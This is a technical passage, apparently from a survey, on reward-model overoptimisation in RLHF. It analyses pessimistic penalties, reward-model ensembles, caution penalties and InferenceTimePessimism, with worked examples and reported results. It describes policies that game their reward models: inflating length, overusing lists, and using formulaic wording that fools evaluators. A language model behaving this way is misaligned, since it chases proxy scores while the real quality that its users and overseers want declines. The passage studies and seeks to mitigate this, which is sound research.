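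AdvPO then trains the policy on the worst weights in the region. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as answers that raters preferred. Within this region, the policy's lowest advantage over the reference responses is the estimated advantage minus b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). This is the same formula as in pessimistic maximum likelihood, with the reference responses as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues maximise it with PPO and keep the usual KL penalty.

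AdvPO penalises the average features of the policy's responses, which is less cautious than penalising each response separately. Suppose half of the responses have a value of 1 on some unfamiliar feature and the other half have −1. The reward of each response is uncertain, so separate penalties would add up. But if the reward model has the wrong weight for this feature, it overrates one half by as much as it underrates the other, and the errors cancel in the average reward. The average of the feature is zero, so AdvPO subtracts nothing for it.

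The derivation of u assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an extra constant c in the error limit. Zhang and colleagues drop c because it is the same for all responses and so doesn't affect their ranking. The constant still adds 2c to the possible regret, though, by the three-line argument.

M also differs from Σ in that it sums the features of each response instead of the feature differences within each pair. If the two responses in every training pair are equally polite, the value of politeness can't be learned from the comparisons, but M can still indicate that politeness is well covered. AdvPO can therefore assign low uncertainty to an excessively polite response.

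### How AdvPO performed

Zhang and colleagues first repeated the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 13 billion parameters labelled comparisons for a proxy with 7 billion, and they flipped 30% of the labels at random. They used Anthropic's conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant and the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. They removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimisation. Under plain PPO, the gold score rose and then fell on both datasets while the proxy score kept rising. The last-layer uncertainty grew with the gap between the two scores. Under AdvPO, the policy stayed closer to its starting point and kept a high gold score.

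They then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 conversation prompts and 100 posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order. Three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it judged the pair a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Conversations: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
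|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO with a separate penalty for each response | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO beat every opponent, but much of its lead on summaries came from the reference responses. When PPO also had them, the lead shrank from 57 points to 16, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one such test in ten. The choice of checkpoint may also have helped AdvPO. The researchers took the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, but for AdvPO they also required that the uncertainty had stopped rising.

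### If u is too small somewhere

If C's uncertainty in the first table were estimated as 0.2 instead of 0.6, its cautious score would be 0.8. The pessimistic rule would then pick C, although it might be worth only 0.4, and line 3 of the argument would fail. Line 1 requires u to limit underrating only under the comparison policy, but line 3 requires it to limit overrating for any response the rule might pick. A rule that searches many responses is likely to find some with both an inflated score and an understated uncertainty, which is the winner's curse again. Jin and colleagues therefore require the limit to hold for every state, action and step at once.

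AdvPO has no such guarantee in practice, because Zhang and colleagues chose b by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and looking for a value that kept the uncertainty stable and gave a high validation reward. They explain that a region that is too small may not contain the true reward, one that is too large makes the policy too cautious, and the right size is hard to know in advance.

Two recent papers offer ways to set the size of the penalty. One of them, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), derives a lower limit on the reward from the approximate distribution of the estimated weights in large samples. Its version of best-of-n sampling returns the candidate with the highest lower limit instead of the highest score. Because the limit relies on a large-sample approximation, its stated confidence level is only approximate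 when data are limited.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the reward of each response by a probability distribution. An adversary may make the distribution worse, but is penalised by β times the KL divergence from the original. The resulting cautious reward is −β log of the average of e^(−r/β). For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). The paper proposes taking β from the KL penalty already used in training, which leaves no extra parameter to tune.

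That choice can decide which response wins. If σ is half of u in the first table, β = 0.1 gives cautious rewards of 0.60 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.55 for C, so B wins. With β = 0.3, C wins with 0.85. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two penalties have different purposes and that they set the two coefficients equal for simplicity. They stress that the correction helps only if σ tracks the reward model's real error. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how often σ does so.

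### If the true reward is outside the model

The confidence region limits error only if some list of weights reproduces the true reward. Suppose length is the only feature, and longer answers are better only up to the lengths in the training data. With a hundred times as much data, u is about ten times smaller at every length, including lengths absent from the data. The rule then subtracts less from the proxy reward for very long answers, even though the proxy is no more accurate there, so more data of the same kind would make the rule worse at catching this error.

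Allowing more complicated rewards doesn't fully solve the problem. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues consider rewards that are smooth but nonlinear in the weights. Their error bound includes a curvature term that doesn't shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. The result still assumes that the true reward belongs to the chosen family. Later work often keeps the linear assumption. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a linear reward on fixed features to connect its training penalty with optimisation against the worst reward in a confidence region.

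### Good responses that the data don't cover

The pessimistic rule rejects response C, even though C might be by far the best of the three. The guarantee allows this because it permits a regret of 1.2 against C. In general, the returned policy is worth at least r(π) − 2u(π) for every policy π, so an excellent policy that the data hardly cover does not strengthen the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues say pessimism is meant to penalise rarely seen responses, but these may be unusually good as well as unusually bad.

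The remedy is to collect data where u is large. If C's proxy score stayed at 1.0, the rule would switch to C once C's uncertainty fell below 0.3. Because u shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, halving it takes about four times as much relevant data. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare the pair of responses whose difference in features is least covered by existing comparisons. This works only while raters are available and can judge the unfamiliar responses.

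### Is a KL penalty enough without pessimism?

There is some disagreement about whether training with a KL penalty needs pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that it does. In the paper's example, one of two actions has a slightly higher estimated reward but much higher uncertainty, and the usual methods treat the estimates as exact. The paper therefore adds pessimism to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

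*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), however, proves that using the estimated reward without subtracting an uncertainty estimate gives guarantees of the same order as pessimistic methods. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy never makes a response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the optimiser can't concentrate on a rare, overrated response. The two approaches also perform similarly in the paper's simulations.

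Wu and colleagues' result depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. The coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most e^(1/β), so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the average error under that policy to √(e^(1/β) · m). With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, this limit is about 0.016 for β = 1 and about 1.5 for β = 0.1, which is more than the whole range of the reward. Wu and colleagues also measure regret after subtracting the KL penalty, so they compare against the best policy under that penalty, which may have a much lower true reward than the best policy without it. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that the true preferences belong to the family of models they fit.

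## Can disagreement among reward models stand in for their error?

The guarantee for pessimistic rules holds only if the uncertainty estimate is at least as large as the proxy's error. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models for the same task (an ensemble) and measure how much their scores differ. If the models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them usually gets lower scores from the others. A mistake they all share produces no disagreement, so the response looks reliable. In experiments, ensembles have usually reduced overoptimisation, but some errors remained because every model shared them.

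### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores:

- the mean
- the minimum, which is the lowest score
- the variance penalty, which is the mean minus λ times the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean)

Suppose five reward models score two responses, and λ = 0.5.

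| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, −0.4 | 0.7 from all five |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The mean picks A, and the other two rules pick B. B is the better choice if the fifth model is right about A, but A is better if the other four are right.

B wins only narrowly under the variance penalty, and A wins if λ is below about 0.44. The choice also depends on the scale of the scores, because variance is in squared units. If every model's scores were half as large, A would win by 0.39 to 0.35, although no model's ranking of the two responses would change. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem.

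Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the scores also need a common zero. Human comparisons don't fix one, so each model may add a different constant to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose the fifth model adds 2. It still prefers B by 1.1 points, but now gives A 1.6 and B 2.7. The lowest scores become 1.1 for A and 0.7 for B, so the minimum picks A, and so does the variance penalty. The mean still prefers A by the same margin as before. To fix the zero, Eisenstein and colleagues penalise the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. (Their printed formula adds this term to an objective that they maximise, but it should subtract it.)

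### When the lowest score is safe

The minimum is safe if, for every response, at least one model, not necessarily the same one each time, does not overestimate the true reward. The lowest score then never exceeds the true reward, so the chosen response is worth at least its lowest score. Its regret against any other response is at most the amount by which the lowest score underestimates the other response's true reward.

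Coste and colleagues write that this condition prevents overoptimisation, but it only limits how far the true reward can fall. Suppose training moves the policy from a response with a true reward of 1.0 and a lowest score of 0 to one with a true reward of 0.5 and a lowest score of 0.5. The condition holds for both responses, but the true reward falls as the lowest score rises.

The condition is also hard to meet. If five models make independent errors and each overrates half of all responses, all five overrate one response in 32. A best-of-n search through 12,500 candidates would include about 390 such responses. Most would be only slightly overrated, but the search tends to select those that all five models overrate a lot.

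No way of combining the scores helps if all the models share the same error. Suppose all five give response C a score of 1.5, but its true reward is −1. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all give C 1.5 and rank it above A and B. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the general result in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If we change each response's true reward by some amount and every model's error by the opposite amount, the scores stay the same, so they can't show whether C's true reward is 1.5 or −1. Determining which is correct requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

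### Small reward models against a larger one

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models with the same pretrained network, data and settings. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data.

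The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the reward score's zero lies, so they are hard to compare with other experiments. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed overoptimisation with clean or noisy labels, but the mean did with noisy labels.

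Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the final gold score. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered the score considerably.

Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. So optimising the mean moves a policy towards responses on which the models disagree, and the penalty largely prevents this.

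Using four models instead of three helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference. The gains persisted with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy. But these were small models from 2023, and the label errors were random flips, which don't favour any particular kind of response. Human raters, however, may consistently prefer longer answers, for example, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

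### Do different starting points help?

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences to test whether an ensemble is more useful if its members also differ in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of general text. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built pretrain ensembles, whose five members had different pretraining seeds, and finetune ensembles, whose five members shared a pretrained model.

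The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but similar accuracy there doesn't imply that models will favour the same responses under optimisation. For Reddit summaries, the largest models ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different summaries first among the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

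A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the Reddit summaries selected by best-of-n sampling with the largest models. It preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy in 90% of cases for the pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. The choice of members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. More cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller models on this task, but the minimum was worse overall.

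For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of several KL penalty weights. A weaker penalty let the policy move further from its starting point. With single reward models and many finetune ensembles, this eventually lowered the policy's score from the larger reward model. With pretrain ensembles, the score fell only when the members were of the smallest size. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those data, showed more overoptimisation.

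### The errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies actually wrote. They identified five changes that even the pretrain ensemble did not prevent:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the training responses were lists, whether raters had preferred them or not.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
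- Those summaries also copied about twice as much text from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers.

A model that scores only accuracy may score a summary higher for leaving out a number, because an omitted number can't be wrong. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries of Reddit posts, and optimisation amplified that slight preference until the summaries doubled in length.

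Disagreement is least informative far from the training data, where Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose five reward models have learned from short answers that every extra 100 words adds 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points respectively, but answers actually get worse beyond 200 words. The lowest score still rises by 0.90 points per 100 words, however long the answer is, and the mean minus one standard deviation rises by 0.93. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 does eventually stop the rise, because the variance grows with the square of the length, but only at 20,000 words.

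Here the disagreement does grow with distance from the data, but like the confidence region in the previous section, it doesn't account for the possibility that the relationship is nonlinear.

### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Most errors are neither fully shared nor fully independent. Suppose J reward models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula for the variance of the error in their mean score:

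σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The expected variance of the scores around their mean, which is the disagreement, is σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J if the models have a common zero. These two quantities always add up to σ². For five models with σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with the least disagreement therefore has the least reliable mean. Within a single ensemble, disagreement can still be a useful warning if σ² varies across responses, since both columns then rise together. But inferring the size of the error from the size of the disagreement also requires knowing ρ.

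The formula also gives the number of independent models whose mean would be equally accurate, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a convergence rate for an ensemble average to explain why ensembles help. But when errors are correlated, a variance of ρσ² remains no matter how many models are added.

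Selection then magnifies the error that remains after averaging. If the errors are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the largest error among K candidates averages at most s√(2 log K). With 12,500 candidates, this bound is 4.3σ for a single model, 3.4σ for five models with ρ = 0.5, and 3.1σ for an unlimited number of them. An ensemble that took five times as much compute to train would lower the bound by less than a quarter.

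Correlated errors are common among current language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models are more likely to make the same errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when each is accurate. Replacing the members of an ensemble with more accurate models might therefore make their agreement less informative.

In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four evaluators were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose own random errors look exactly like errors that all four share.

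Another test avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem, and five evaluators scored them. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean of the five scores found a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single evaluator's score (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Afrin and Shihab also tried the minimum, an uncertainty penalty and three other rules, and none was clearly better than the mean. Choosing by the mean found a correct solution for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had one among their candidates. The model rarely solved these problems, so the comparison could easily have missed small differences between the rules.

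### Cheaper ensembles

Five large reward models need five times the memory of one. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use low-rank adapters to reduce the memory needed in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The ensemble members share W, but each has its own A and B. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the trained parameters of all five members together equalled 1.25% of the model's parameter count.

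Adapters that start from the same network can end up very similar, so Zhai and colleagues also reward diversity during training. They stack the A matrices of all members and divide the nuclear norm of the result (the sum of its singular values) by its overall size. For two members that each have a single row of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. A higher ratio means that the members respond to different features of the input, but they can still make the same mistakes. The diversity term raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% for the larger reward model but made no clear difference for a smaller one.

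The policy then optimises the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation, with a separate KL penalty. In a summarisation task with a gold reward model, optimising the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to marked overoptimisation, which the uncertainty penalty eliminated. On assistant conversations, the method also reached higher gold scores than training with a single reward model. However, the gold model used for the conversations had 3 billion parameters, while the reward model it was used to evaluate had 7 billion. Zhai and colleagues chose this gold model because it had been trained on more data. They acknowledge that the method can penalise good responses too heavily when they differ only slightly from familiar ones.

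Sharing the entire network and training only several final scoring layers takes even fewer resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) does this for ten reward models based on Gemma 2B, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Storing ten separate models would take about 90 gigabytes, while the shared version takes about 9. The ten models still disagreed on standard test prompts, but they all score the same features, so an error in those features affects every model. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that ensembles of adapters resist reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers.

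All these methods use less compute by sharing a pretrained network, but in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, this sharing made finetune ensembles less effective.

### Evaluators from different developers

A more varied ensemble could combine language models from different organisations. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without showing it the answers. Four evaluators each estimated the probability that the answer to "Is the answer correct?" was "Yes". One was the model being trained, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. All four were general language models prompted with a question, not reward models fitted to human comparisons.

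The reward was the mean of the logarithms of the four probabilities. This makes it cautious, because a single low estimate lowers it sharply. If three evaluators give a solution a 90% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 29%.

The ensemble made the reward smoother but did not prevent overoptimisation. As with a single evaluator, accuracy first improved and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The trained model had learned formulaic wording that most evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong. With a single evaluator, this wording typically consisted of empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

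Rentschler and Roberts got much better results when they went back to a single evaluator and gave it the true answers to some of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Supplying answers is less help in tasks where nobody knows the right answer to any problem.

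### Penalising unfamiliar responses

An alternative to measuring agreement among several reward models is to check whether a response resembles those on which a single reward model is likely to be accurate. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a way to do this in best-of-n sampling. They call it caution because it reverses curiosity, an older technique that rewards a system for exploring situations whose features it predicts badly.

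The method has four steps:

1. Take a trained reward model and record the numbers that one of its internal layers produces for each response.
2. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers for ordinary responses from the language model. This needs prompts but no human labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the actual numbers. It should be small for familiar kinds of response and large for unusual ones.
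4. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the reward model's score, and pick the candidate with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, but also applied it to MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates and, in brackets, the highest percentage at any number of candidates.

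| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline, and at 512 candidates its accuracy was 9.6 points higher than that of the reward model alone. The text describes the improvement as monotonic, but in the table accuracy falls 1.5 points from its peak. The headline gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and appear to compare caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's peak and final accuracy, respectively.

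On the other two tasks, the best rule was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar response. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination still fell 7.5 points below its peak. The penalty therefore helps on prompts beyond those the predictor was trained on, but these results don't show that subtracting it makes a bad reward model reliable.

The right weight for the penalty depends on how good the reward model is, which the designers don't know. On GSM8K, the best weight was 0.8 on a scale from 0 (only the reward model) to 1 (only the penalty), so the penalty apparently counted four times as much as the reward.

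Larger predictors reproduced the internal numbers more accurately but were slightly worse at preventing the decline, because they also predicted unusual responses well. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's internal layer with a random network, accuracy with 512 candidates fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same weight. So the prediction error is a useful signal only if the predictor is neither too weak nor too good, and if the features it predicts are relevant to the task. The guarantee for pessimistic rules requires an upper limit on the reward model's error, and the prediction error does not provide one.

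In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. Caution moved it down to 996th, probably because the solution lacked the required format for the final answer. The penalty may therefore have detected the unusual format rather than the faulty reasoning.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n sampling, but in a simplified setting that they stress isn't meant to be realistic. Responses are normally distributed vectors, both rewards are linear, and the true reward depends only on features that the reward model scores perfectly. The reward model's errors all come from other features. If the two sets of features are independent, ordinary best-of-n sampling still keeps improving, only more slowly, as in the earlier example of normally distributed noise. The theorem therefore shows an advantage for caution but doesn't explain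 the fall in true reward that the method is meant to prevent.

The setting also leaves out errors on familiar responses. In Wahi's example with five outputs, proxy B gave its highest score, 0.90, to the most common output, which was worthless. A predictor trained on typical outputs would reproduce that output's features especially well, so the penalty for caution would be almost zero and the output would still score highest.

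## When should a language model's search against a reward model stop?

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n makes the language model more likely to find a good response, but it also makes it more likely that a response will win because of the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret, with one term for each effect. The bound implies a best n, but even that n can leave several times more regret than necessary. They therefore propose a pessimistic rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which keeps overoptimisation within a fixed limit however many responses are drawn. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds the best n more directly, using a calibration set of responses with true scores.

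### One term falls with n and the other grows

As before, m is the reward model's mean squared error and C is the coverage coefficient, here that of the comparison policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n sampling is at most

C/n + √(n · m),

provided that n is somewhat larger than C.

The first term covers good responses that are missing from the n candidates. Suppose the comparison policy gives one excellent response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, which gives that response once in 100,000 times. C is then about 11. A thousand draws would almost always miss the response, which reduces the true reward by up to 0.01, close to the C/n value of 0.011. In general, n draws tend to miss responses that are more than n times as likely under the comparison policy as under the reference policy, and these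 make up at most a share C/n of the comparison policy's responses.

The second term covers the reward model's errors. Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under best-of-n sampling is at most √(n · m).

With C = 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the two terms are:

| n | C/n | √(n · m) | Limit on regret |
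|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, at n = (2C/√m)^(2/3), or about 159. The limit there is about 0.19. The best rate any rule can achieve is √(C · m), or about 0.03 with the same constants left out. The ratio of the limit to this rate grows as reward models improve. Cutting the root-mean-square error to a tenth cuts √(C · m) to a tenth, but it cuts the limit for the best n only to about a fifth.

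### Why a better choice of n doesn't close the gap

The real regret might be lower than these upper bounds, but Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases it matches them up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The first lower bound covers the case where n is large. Suppose a group of rare responses has total probability 1/n and the reward model overrates each by √(n · m), so the mean squared error is exactly m. All other responses are worth 0.5 and are scored correctly, while the reward model scores the rare ones very slightly above 0.5. At least 63% of the time, the n candidates include a rare response, and best-of-n sampling picks one. With n = 159, this loses about 0.08 of true reward compared with a policy that avoids the rare responses, even though that policy's C is barely above 1.

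The second lower bound applies to every n. Even if some good policy has a C below a fixed constant (again ignoring logarithms), there is a case in which best-of-n sampling has a regret of about m^(1/3). With too few draws, the candidates may lack a response that matters, which can add about 1/n to the regret. With too many, the reward model's errors can add about √(n · m). The larger of these two amounts is smallest at n = m^(−1/3), where both equal m^(1/3). A root-mean-square error of 0.01 (m = 0.0001) gives a regret of about 0.046 at n ≈ 22, while √(C · m) is only about 0.01 when C is close to 1.

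Best-of-n sampling does better when no response is far more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. If no response is more than 10 times as likely, the chance that the samples miss the responses that matter shrinks exponentially with n, and the first term becomes e^(−n/10). The best n is then about 50, and the limit is about 0.08. This condition is much stricter than C = 10, which allows a few responses to have enormous ratios.

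### How InferenceTimePessimism works

In best-of-n sampling, n sets both the amount of computation and the degree of caution. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two by adding a penalty weight β. It aims for the policy with the highest value of

average proxy score − β · (C − 1)/2,

where C is now the coverage coefficient of the policy itself. The penalty is therefore β times half the chi-squared divergence.

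This penalty is a form of pessimism. The proxy overrates a policy by at most √(C · m) on average, which is at most βC/2 + m/(2β) because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Subtracting the constant m/(2β) from the objective therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's true reward. This holds for every β, though the constant is large when β is small.

The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight,

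w(y) = max(0, (proxy score of y − λ)/β),

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below the cutoff are never chosen. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially.

A language model has far too many possible responses to compute this policy directly, so the algorithm approximates it in three steps:

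1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cutoff λ at which the average weight of these responses is 1.
3. Draw new responses one at a time, up to n of them. Accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the weight of a response with the highest possible score, and return the first one accepted.

If the algorithm accepts none of the n new responses, it returns one more random draw.

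Suppose the first step produces ten responses, six scoring 0.2, three scoring 0.6 and one scoring 1.0, which is the highest possible score. If these ten are representative, the final response has each score with the following probability:

| β | Cutoff λ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.6 | Score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |

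With β = 0.1, the highest weight M is (1 − 0.45)/0.1 = 5.5. The third step always accepts a response that scores 1.0 and accepts one that scores 0.6 about 27% of the time. It takes an average of 5.5 draws to accept a response.

The straight-line weights also keep the computation manageable. For rewards between 0 and 1, M is at most 1/β + 1, which is 11 when β = 0.1. Simulating the policy for a KL penalty with the same β could take about e^(1/β) draws, or about 22,000.

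A larger n makes the estimate of λ more accurate and the third step more likely to accept a response, but it doesn't change the policy the algorithm approximates. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, every additional candidate pushes the choice further towards the highest proxy scores.

### What the guarantee requires

The three-line argument for pessimistic rules applies here too. If the algorithm could sample exactly from the ideal policy, its regret against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C would be at most

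√(C · m) + βC/2 + m/(2β).

The second and third terms measure the loss from too much and too little caution, respectively. Huang and colleagues prove that the actual algorithm achieves the same three terms, up to constants, for every n above roughly 1/β times a logarithm.

The best choice is β = √(m/C), which makes the total 2√(C · m). In the running example, β should be about 0.003, and the regret of the ideal policy is at most 0.063. The algorithm then needs at least several hundred draws, which is more than the best n for best-of-n sampling. In the worst case, though, any algorithm that only samples and scores responses needs at least about 1/√m draws to reach the best rate, which is 100 here.

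Choosing β well is the difficult part, because designers usually don't know m or C, and both can vary between prompts. If β is ten times too large or too small, the limit rises from 0.063 to 0.19. Huang and colleagues argue that the rule still improves on best-of-n sampling, because best-of-n can't reach the best rate even when m and C are known.

The paper's term "scaling-monotonic" describes the limit on the algorithm's regret, not the true reward. According to a footnote, if the algorithm starts out better than its guarantee, its performance may decline as n grows, though never below the guaranteed level. With a badly chosen β, that level can be too low to be useful.

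### How it performed against best-of-n sampling

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, the harder maths problems of MATH, and college maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from these. Their four reward models ranged in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ArmoRM (8 billion).

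The table shows the relative change in accuracy on GSM8K with 8,192 candidates, compared with a single response from the language model. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 to 2 points.

| Language model | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
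| Mistral 7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Llama 3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n sampling made every language model less accurate than if it had answered once, and pessimism prevented this. With the strong one, best-of-n sampling did at least as well as pessimism, and clearly better for Mistral. On one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. Best-of-n sampling with a large enough n would therefore always choose a correct answer to that problem, and pessimism could only make that less likely.

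The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β they had tried but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n performs about as well. InferenceTimePessimism chooses the same response as best-of-n sampling when β is small enough, so its loss for Mistral is surprising and suggests that the researchers didn't try small enough values.

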